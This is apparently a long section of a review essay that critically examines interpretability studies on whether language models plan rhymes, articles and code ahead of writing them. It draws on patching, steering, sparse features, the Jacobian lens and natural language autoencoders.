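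No one has yet changed these factors one at a time. The most useful experiment would be to take Gemma 2 2B, add an averaged vector at "about" in Jacopin's poem, let the model write the whole fourth line, and count any word in the target family as a success. Jacopin's later failure to redirect rhymes by patching the newline in this model doesn't settle the question, because in most of the models Ma and Rui tested, redirecting the rhyme also failed at the newline but worked at the rhyme-setting word.

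### A new plan or a new cue?

Changing a model's rhyme by intervening on the word that sets it doesn't by itself show that the model planned the rhyme. A model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line also uses that word, so the intervention may change the cue without affecting any plan.

This objection applies fully to patching every layer. Ma and Rui's donor and recipient prompts differ only in the word that sets the rhyme, and that word affects later tokens only through the vectors at its position. If both words are single tokens, replacing those vectors at every layer is almost the same as typing the other word, except that attention in the first layer can still reach the original word's embedding. The 59% for Llama 1B is therefore roughly how often the model would rhyme with the new word if the prompt contained it. Any model that can rhyme should do well on this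 test, whether or not it plans.

Patching a single later layer is slightly more informative, because it shows which layers still get the rhyme from that position. But an improvising model would also need to get the rhyme from there when it predicts the last word.

A steering vector works in much the same way. When Maar and colleagues steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they make the vector at "brick" more like the vectors at "pain" or "rain". Steering there could succeed even if the position represented only how the current word sounds, but they take success as a sign of a planned rhyme.

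Interventions at the newline are less open to the objection, because they work only if the model has moved information about the rhyme there. But the model might have moved only a copy of the cue. The five heads in Gemma 3 27B attend mostly to the rhyme-setting word, as expected if they pass on its sound. A model could keep that sound at the newline and still not choose the rhyming word until the end of the line.

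Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", which both rhyme with "tight", the last word of the first line. They built the vectors from prompts that strongly suggested one word or the other and added them at the newline. The required sound was the same either way, so a different cue for the sound can't explain the effect in Gemma 3 27B. But the vectors might have changed the subject of the line, for instance to darkness or brightness. The vectors also came from only a handful of prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence that the newline holds a particular word. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

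### Evidence from the words in between

To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of each generated line made its rhyming ending more likely. Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the word "trick" and the first line, which had set the rhyme, then had the model supply the last word again. If it still produced "-ick" words unusually often, the remaining words must have favoured them.

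To estimate chance, they measured how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. All 23 models beat this baseline. When the models had written the line under steering, the last word came from the target family about as often as it came from the original family without steering. The vector had changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

The two lines' shared subject could also explain the result without steering. A first line about stars may end in "night", and a second line about them may naturally end in "light" or "bright", even if the rhyme did not affect the model's computation until the last word. The comparison with other families does not rule this out.

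Steering is a better test because the first line still belongs to the original rhyme family, so its subject gives the second line no particular reason to lead up to the new rhyme. The steering vector could still carry some meaning, since "-ain" words include "rain" and "pain", but averaging over many words and subjects should reduce this. The steered results are therefore fairly good evidence that the models use the rhyme when choosing earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen got less clear results when they steered sparse rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. When the models continued from the in-between words of those runs without steering, they still produced the original rhyme almost 60% of the time.

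In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that help steering at the newline change later words in the second line. They steered layer 27 at the newline and looked for points in the second line where this strongly changed the next word. For example, after "And stood for years, enduring", the model was more likely to continue with "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31 with those from the steered run.

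| Normal continuation | Steered continuation | Share of the steering effect recovered by the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| day and the night | ages they sing | 66% |

The effect here is the change in the score difference between the first tokens of the two continuations. In the last example, the two heads recovered 66% of this effect, but the model still scored the first token of its normal continuation slightly higher. Maar and colleagues chose these four couplets because steering affected them strongly, so the percentages may not be typical.

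The heads act before the rhyme is due, sometimes several words earlier. They attend to the rhyme-setting word and the newline throughout the second line, but affect the model's predictions only at certain points, usually near its end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information into predictions of particular words.

This also bears on Jacopin's claim that changes in attention carry plans. The two heads attend to the same places throughout the line, and the steering vector changes the information they read there. In this model, at least, attention heads help carry out the plan, but a residual-stream vector can still redirect it.

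### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Maar and colleagues also used question answering to test whether a planned word affects an earlier one. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and wrote questions that suggested one or the other. For each noun, they used 13 questions to build a steering vector and five to test it. They also wrote seven neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which could be answered with "an elephant" or "a whale".

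Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question. In all 23 models, steering toward a noun that starts with a consonant increased the use of "a" and reduced "an", and steering toward a noun that starts with a vowel did the opposite. The nouns also changed, but when a question strongly suggested the original answer, the new noun appeared much less often than it did on questions where it was the expected answer. The two heads that matter for rhymes contributed little to these answers, so the models seem to use different components for the two tasks.

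The change in article doesn't prove that the model had planned the noun. All the training questions for "eye" call for "an", and those for "heart" call for "a", so the vector might promote the article directly. Once the model has written "a", it is more likely to choose a noun that starts with a consonant.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B used verbs to address this problem. The model read questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and had to continue from "Now there". The correct continuation is "are 3". On this question, steering toward the answer "1" at the question mark made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When Maar and colleagues typed "is" themselves without steering, the model never answered "1". The vector must therefore have affected the number other than by changing the verb.

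That was one of the most successful cases. Across all the test questions with the answer "3", steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. There seem to have been only ten of these questions, so the one about keys could account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

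## Sparse features and the search for a plan at the newline

Of the 14 models that Ma and Rui patched, only Gemma 3 27B regularly changed its rhyme when they replaced the vector at the newline. The idea that a model might keep a plan there came from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that used sparse features. The newline is therefore a natural place to check whether sparse features can reveal plans that other methods miss.

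### "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from "rabbit", the last word of the carrot couplet. They computed an attribution graph for it, a diagram of which CLT features activated which others on the way to an output. The graph led back to the newline. Features active on "it" activated features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et", which activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Those word features contributed to "say 'rabbit'" features at the end of the line.

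The features for the two candidate words were active only at the newline. To test whether the position mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, then measured the probability of a different last word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline. The words between the newline and the last word apparently stayed the same in this test, so changes in those words can't explain the new ending.

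The researchers also looked for backward planning. The graph for the word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which activated features that usually precede phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit" and had the model rewrite the whole line, it changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit".

To test this beyond one couplet, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". None of the printed examples rhymes with its first line, so the feature can't just be passing on the sound of that line. One of the "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

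The 70% is how often the model follows a plan that researchers inject. How often it makes its own plan is less certain, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, either the CLT has no feature for the planned word or the model didn't plan.

The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in French. One important step seemed to work by changing where heads attended, and they described it as "invisible to our current approach". Jacopin quoted this remark about antonyms to point out a gap in the account of rhyming. The limitation also applies to the poem, because the graph doesn't show what made heads attend to the newline.

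Attribution graphs gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. They caution that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans over a much shorter distance, in five Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 14B parameters. In the main task, the model had to choose "a" or "an" before a noun it had not yet written, as in the earlier accountant example. Of the 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 required "an". Every model usually got "a" right. The two smallest models always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models sometimes got "an" right, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

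The researchers used per-layer transcoders, which resemble CLTs except that each feature writes only to its own layer. At the word "is", they found features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", which activated "say 'an'" features. To find such planning features automatically, they searched for features that promoted the planned word directly, or that had this word in five of the ten texts that activated them most.

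Setting the planning features to zero made the correct article less likely in cases that a model had got right. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong, while boosting random features didn't help. Both changes to the planning features affected "an" but had almost no effect on "a", perhaps because "a" is the default and a model needs the noun only to choose "an".

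The 4B and 8B models also improved when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features, so they seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Far fewer planning features were active when these models wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an".

The earlier experiments with averaged vectors left open whether steering toward a noun directly promoted its article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore seem to promote "an" largely through the "say 'an'" features. This link depends on context, however. When they used the same planning features to steer children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a"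 or "an" before it.

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case "an" would only be the start of the planned phrase. Hanna and Ameisen doubt this because they found the same pattern in sentences such as "Now there is 1 dog left", where such a unit is less plausible. Small models could do the subtraction in this task but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they failed at grammatical agreement.

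Results in other languages were mixed. The models had few planning features for Spanish nouns, and changing those features had little effect on the choice between "el" and "la". In Chinese, a noun that follows a number needs a matching measure word, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between ten Chinese sentences produced the expected measure word 20% to 52% of the time, and the rate generally rose with model size.

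### Fetching a rhyme near the end of the line

A couplet requires the same models to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a rhyme, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

The attribution graphs for the larger models suggest more improvisation than the graph for Haiku does. The larger models write most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line activate and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyming sound from there.

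Several experiments support this account. When the researchers boosted the features that mark the approaching end of a line too early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner. When they reversed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

Their transcoder graphs can't show changes in attention either, so Hanna and Ameisen measured attention separately. They found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they reversed the features, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. This also reduced rhyming, but less than reversing the features did.

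To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with another rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They count this as forward planning, and it meets their definition. But the intervention may have changed only the cue, as with steering at the rhyme-setting word. They say the model looks up this cue near the end of the line.

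The researchers found little backward planning. In the two largest models, steering changed the words in between more than random sampling did, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. When they kept steering, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the new ones.

There were some signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a particular word became active before the phrase containing it, as when a "say 'night'" feature became active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering stories with such features sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But at most 10% of the 14B model's steered outputs contained the target word, made sense and had adapted to it.

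### Why two tests of the middle words disagree

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from a similar idea, though the two tests differ in several ways. They found that the words in between favoured the rhyme in all 23 of their models, including Qwen3 models, and they see parallels between their planning circuits and those in Haiku.

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
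| How they changed the rhyme | Sparse rhyme features at the end of the first line | An averaged vector at the rhyme-setting word or newline |
| First line while testing the middle words | Still in the prompt | Removed |
| Comparison | Original middle words against steered ones | The intended rhyme family against the others |
| Evidence of backward planning | The steered words make the new rhyme easier to reach | The intended rhyme appears more often than chance |

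Whether the first line is present probably matters most. If it is still there, a model can take the rhyme directly from it, whatever the middle words suggest. When Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering, the original cue was available again, so it isn't surprising that the models mostly went back to the original rhyme. When the researchers kept steering, the altered cue already favoured the new rhyme, so the middle words could add less. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test can detect a much weaker preference.

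The interventions may also have differed in quality. Hanna and Ameisen say that their rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, and the models often represent a rhyme's vowel and final consonant with separate features. If they changed only some of these features, the new plan may have been too weak to reshape the line. Both results fit a model in which the rhyme influences the middle words but isn't the main influence on them. Running both tests on the same generated lines would show whether this explanation is right.

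### Plans for poems and code in Gemma 2 2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) also used sparse features to search for plans in Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Jacopin's six methods failed. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features as transcoders do but reconstruct the same activations they take in. They set two criteria for a feature $f$ that is active at token $t$ while the model is about to write word $y_n$.

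1. **Future-token encoding.** The vector $d_f$ that the feature writes promotes some later word $y_m$, which has to be among the highest-scoring words when they convert $d_f$ into scores for the vocabulary.
2. **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the vector, $x_t \leftarrow x_t - \alpha d_f$, changes the next word $y_n$, changes at least one word between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

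A feature counts as planning if it meets both criteria, and as improvisation if it promotes $y_m$ but affects the output only just before $y_m$ is due. Nainani and colleagues excluded cases where $y_m$ was already in the prompt or where the subtraction produced nonsense.

Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", but those that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it. This fits Jacopin's later findings in the base model, though it comes from only one couplet. The criteria could also miss a plan for a sound, because they require a feature to promote a particular future word.

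The researchers then took 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. They classified the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one planning example, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list and later used the index "1" to select that element. Subtracting features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the function ended there.

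This example also shows a weakness in the second criterion. Once the model closes the bracket, the "1" is bound to disappear, because the code that would have contained it no longer exists. Anything that disrupted the comma might have had the same result. The claim that the feature held a plan therefore depends mainly on its vector promoting "1".

Another example is harder to accept. The model wrote a formula for the n-th tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for a "2" in that formula to a first-layer feature at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. If this is the "find" in an instruction to find the n-th tetrahedral number, it comes before the words that specify which number to compute. A vector never depends on later words, so in that case the feature could not have contained a plan for this formula.

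In their comparison, the base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems only about 1 time in 80, but the planning problems may simply have been harder. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model used a wrong formula with a minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula.

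### An effect only next to the output

In September 2026, Jacopin tested whether the newline result in Haiku extends to small open models. The study used four models and several open CLTs, in seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. Each prompt was a short poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin applied suppress-and-inject at every token and at eight strengths.

| Model | Size of CLT | Highest probability of the injected word |
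|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 features | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 features | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 features per layer | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, two rhymes | 20,000 features per layer | About 5 and 2 in a million |
| Qwen3 1.7B, two rhymes | 20,000 features per layer | About 2 and 1 in a million |

In six of the seven combinations, the intervention worked best at the final prompt token, and in the seventh it worked best one token earlier. Intervening at a newline had no effect. Jacopin also re-examined 444 pairs from the earlier work, each consisting of a prompt and an injected word. The effect was detectable in 247 pairs, and in all of them it peaked at the final prompt token.

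A reviewer pointed out that such a peak might only indicate where an added vector has the most direct route to the output. To check, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with random ones in three of the combinations. In 25 of 30 attempts, the random feature had the strongest effect on the word it promotes most at the final prompt token, and in the other five it had no clear peak. The position of the peak is therefore not evidence for or against planning.

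The size of the effect did depend on the feature. No random feature raised the word it promoted most above a probability of 0.003, whereas the chosen features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. But these features were chosen because their vectors resembled the embedding of the injected word, so they were well suited to promoting it. A stricter comparison would add the word's own embedding at the same place. If that worked equally well, the effect would not require a CLT.

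Jacopin next moved the intervention to the newline and let the model write the whole last line, as in the Haiku experiment. The four combinations tested, which included a Gemma CLT with 2.5 million features, produced 8,640 lines. Steering strongly affected the next word. With the smaller Gemma CLT, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word "around", whereas none did without steering. But a typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the poem's original rhyme.

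Steering increased the target rhyme in this combination from 21 to 38 of 720 lines, but some of those lines simply ended in "around" again. Without them, the count rose from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin also counted target rhymes only in lines that did not contain "around" anywhere. That count fell from 17 to 0, and he concluded that steering removes rhymes. This doesn't follow, because only 17 steered lines lacked the word, and at the unsteered rate one would expect fewer than 0.5 target rhymes among them.

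This experiment could not rule out a plan at the newline, because it chose its features by searching for vectors that promote a word as output. The Haiku experiment instead used features identified at the newline with an attribution graph. To partly address this, Jacopin examined every active feature at the newlines of one poem per combination, and found that features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. This check would still have missed a feature whose vector didn't resemble any rhyming word.

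### Patching the newline without a transcoder

Patching avoids this problem because it doesn't require finding the right features. Jacopin used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin then replaced the newline's vector at every layer with the one from the other poem and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

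With patching, only 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the donor's rhyme, compared with 4 without it. The difference could be due to chance. If the newline had fully controlled the rhyme, roughly 357 lines (28%) should have switched, because that many rhymed with the poem's own third line without patching. Patching one layer at a time gave 10 switches.

The newline contained some information about the preceding word, since its vectors differed between the two poems. Patching also made the model begin the line with the donor's last word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. But the model apparently did not use the newline when it generated the rhyme about six words later.

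Several controls worked as expected. Replacing a vector with itself changed nothing, and a donor whose last word had the same rhyme had no significant effect on how often the line rhymed. The main limitation is that the test covers only one model. Llama 3.2 1B could not serve as a second because it rhymed on at most 8% of these poems, too few to detect a switch.

Jacopin considers three explanations. Planning at the newline may appear only in larger models, the plan may take a form that the CLTs don't capture, or the models may improvise. The patching result is strong evidence against a hidden plan at Gemma's newline. Jacopin regards improvisation as the simplest explanation but doesn't claim to have shown it. The model could still form a plan at the rhyme-setting word, which the experiment didn't patch, or a few words into the new line.

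The study's other test without transcoders, an attempt to repeat Maar and colleagues' steering, was much smaller than the patching experiment. The 30-point fall in Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate came from six lines that stopped rhyming, which implies a sample of 20. If the sample for Gemma 2 2B was the same size, the model's 20-point rise was a net change of four lines. These are too few lines to show that an averaged vector affects the two model families in opposite ways.

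### How the choice of features affects the result

Results with sparse features can depend heavily on which feature a researcher picks. In one of the Qwen3 0.6B combinations, Jacopin first injected the leading feature for a rhyme group, which made the target word 3.5 times more likely. Injecting the feature that best matched the target word made the word 33,860 times more likely. For another rhyme in the same model, the broader feature worked about three times better than the word-specific one. The best injection strength also varied from 1 to 25.

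Changing how the software ranked features had an equally large effect in Llama. A CLT appeared to do nothing until Jacopin corrected the ranking, after which it raised the target's probability by about 0.9. A per-layer transcoder did slightly better. In Gemma, the same procedure failed with both kinds of transcoder, though features Jacopin picked by hand worked. Someone who tried only the automatic procedure might have concluded that neither transcoder could steer Gemma's rhymes.

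Coverage is another problem. In the April study, Jacopin searched all 2.5 million features of the larger Gemma CLT to extend the method to code and cooking. He compared each feature's output vector with words such as "int", "return", "butter" and "stock". The search produced 1,883 apparent matches for code and 628 for cooking, but on inspection none was specific to either field. Features for "long" were about length in general, and the one for "stock" was about the stock market.

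Sparse features may still reveal plans in code. Nainani and colleagues reported planning in Gemma 2 2B using features for ordinary tokens such as "1" and "sort", from sparse autoencoders with only about 16,000 features per layer. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that planning features usually just represent the planned word, wherever it occurs, so a plan to write "return" could use a general feature for that word. The scan also judged features by the words they promote, so it could have missed a feature that responds to a type of code without promoting any keyword.

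Larger transcoders may fill some of the gaps, but they are expensive to train. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features for Haiku, 12 times as many as the largest CLT Jacopin used. They say that training one can require significant up-front cost and effort, which later use has to justify, and suggest per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons as alternatives. Experiments with transcoders that someone else has already trained need far less compute. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that theirs take about a day on one high-end GPU, but they studied only Qwen3 because comparable transcoders for similarly capable models in other families did not exist.

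### Do sparse features reveal plans that other methods miss?

The clearest evidence would be a model in which sparse features redirect a plan while a well-placed patch or steering vector does not, but none of the models in these studies behaves this way.

| Model | Sparse features | Residual-stream methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Redirect the line from the newline | Not used |
| Gemma 3 27B | Not used | Redirect the rhyme from the newline |
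| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Switch about 40% of rhymes from the end of the first line | Patching the rhyme-setting word switches 53% and 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No effect on the rhyme from the newline | No effect on the rhyme from the newline |

The Qwen3 figures come from different prompts, so they don't show that patching is better, but they also provide no evidence that patching misses rhymes that features can find. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods agree. Haiku remains the strongest case for a plan at the newline, but it can't settle the comparison because outside researchers can't try patching without access to its private weights.

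Sparse features also don't require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. The graph for Haiku showed "rabbit" and "habit" as simultaneous candidates, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation. A patch could have shown that the newline mattered, but not which candidate words the model represented there. Features can also separate things that an averaged vector mixes, such as a noun and its article. Hanna and Ameisen could boost "accountant" and see that this promoted "an".

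## Reading future words from the residual stream without changing it

Sparse features can reveal a planned word that nobody was looking for, but only after someone has trained a transcoder or autoencoder. Other methods translate residual-stream vectors directly into words, which gives another way to test Jacopin's account. Steering would be missing a real plan if researchers could read a coming rhyme in the stream and show that the model relies on it, yet no steering vector could change the rhyme. Reading the rhyme isn't enough to show this, because a model may not use everything that researchers can read.

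### Predicting later tokens from one vector

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined how much a single residual-stream vector reveals about the text beyond the next token. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J should write "New York City". The vector at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain information about "York" and "City".

They first trained linear maps to predict the later tokens from that vector. They also copied the vector into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether the model predicted "New York City". They got the best results by replacing the unrelated prompt with ten vectors optimised to make the model predict the later tokens. This method had over 48% accuracy on later tokens at some middle layers. A baseline that relied on common word pairs scored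 20.1% on the token after next.

Familiar phrases probably explain much of this success. When GPT-J was at least 90% confident of the next token, the method correctly predicted the one after it 95% of the time, compared with 26% when GPT-J's confidence was below 30%. The copying tests also gave the model the correct words in between, so it could use "New" as well as the copied vector to predict "York". Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues did not call this planning.

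### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong and colleagues (2025) did call it planning, in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They asked models to write stories and trained probes on the prompt's activations to predict what the stories would contain. Hanna and Ameisen designed their animal experiment to test this claim. A probe could often predict the animal, but swapping activations rarely changed it.

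The dataset included only the stories in which the model introduced one of the four most common animals. If the four were equally common, random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.25. Qwen3 8B and 32B scored close to 0.6, not far below Llama 3 8B, while the other Qwen3 models scored below 0.5.

The swap guaranteed that the first new word would match the donor's, but the animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. The probe may have picked up the story's setting. A sentence about a pond makes a duck likely, and after the swap the model could still attend to that sentence and choose a duck. Llama 3 8B, the only model in this test from Dong and colleagues' study, responded more to the swap than the Qwen3 models.

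Hanna and Ameisen also argue that the continuations show no sign of backward planning. One reads "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", which would also work with a cat. This argument is weaker than the swap, because a model could select "fox" early and still describe the animal in general terms.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe can detect only what its training examples cover. A "lens" instead turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which takes the vector from an earlier layer and converts it to scores the way the model converts the last layer's vector. This works if both layers represent words along the same directions, which is less likely for earlier layers.

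Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with a Jacobian. This is a matrix that describes how a small change to each number in one vector affects each number in another. For layer $\ell$, they measure how changes at one position $t$ affect the final vectors at that position and all later ones, then average over 1,000 prompts:

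$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling step and $W_U$ converts vectors into token scores. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens. Because the average covers later positions, a high score for a token means that the vector tends to make the model output that token now or later. Averaging over many prompts also removes effects specific to one context.

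Unlike the J-lens, the earlier tuned lens trains a linear map to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the steps in between. The J-lens covers only single-token words, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

It also provides a direction for each word, which researchers can use to intervene. To swap word $s$ for word $t$, Gurnee and colleagues work out how much of each word's direction the current vector contains, $c_s$ and $c_t$, and exchange the two amounts. The change works out to

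$$h \leftarrow h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

The direction $v_t - v_s$ is the same for every prompt, and only the distance depends on the current vector. A swap is therefore much closer to adding a steering vector than to copying activations from another run.

### Swapping "fight" for "light"

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it completed the rhyme with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

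Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap did not work by changing the sound that the model had to match. The swap also changed a word before the rhyme, as backward planning requires. But adding the direction for "light" may make related words such as "morning" more likely even if the model does not plan to end on "light". Making the same swap in prose, where no rhyme is needed, would help distinguish this effect from planning.

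The example is also weak evidence of how far ahead the model plans. The researchers made the swap at every token, so the effect may not have come from the start of the line, where they had read "fight". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that after such a swap "the whole line changes", but only the last two words change in the published example.

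In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token in Claude Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to say. It then wrote worse sonnets than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It also became worse at translation and summarising, so the result doesn't isolate rhyme planning.

### Words that are readable but not used

Another experiment shows directly that a model can represent a word without using it for the current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and set several tasks. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all of them, but swapping it for "French" affected only some. After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish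 when asked to continue the passage.

A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't detect. When the model continued text that had a fixed line width, it broke its lines at about the right length, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. If a model planned its rhymes in a similarly automatic way, the lens could miss the plan.

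The study also suggests that averaged vectors can fail because most of their content can have little effect on the answer. For 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, Gurnee and colleagues made difference-of-means vectors for that fact and split each into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the relevant J-lens directions fixed.

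Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced several of the J-lens results in Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the Jacobian. In a test on GPT-2, however, the logit lens was better than the J-lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places further on, which its design should favour. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so these results may be weak evidence about larger models. But anyone using a J-lens on Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B should first check that it works there. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced an improved version called the J++ Lens in October.

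### Describing an activation in sentences

A list of words can't say how the words relate to each other. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

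$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h).$$

A description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The description doesn't have to be true or even readable to score well, and some early runs ended in garbled text. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. After full training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

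Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the carrot couplet and an NLA to look for a plan in Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the newline's activation mentioned "rabbit" repeatedly, along with "habit". To test whether this mattered, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the newline's activation in one layer.

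One line then became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With a strong enough vector, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense. The researchers acknowledge that the vector might simply have made "mouse" more likely, since the edited description contained that word. Even then, a change at the newline would have affected a word several places later.

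They also tried replacing the newline's whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku result helps fill a gap in the comparison with sparse features, because Lindsey and colleagues had used a CLT to find a plan at the newline in the same model. Replacing a residual-stream vector there can redirect the rhyme too.

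The CLT still helped the researchers choose a layer, since they used an NLA trained at the one where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. In Opus 4.6 they had no such guide and used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

### Checking for invented descriptions

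NLA descriptions sometimes contain made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the couplet, where the description quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which do not appear in the prompt.

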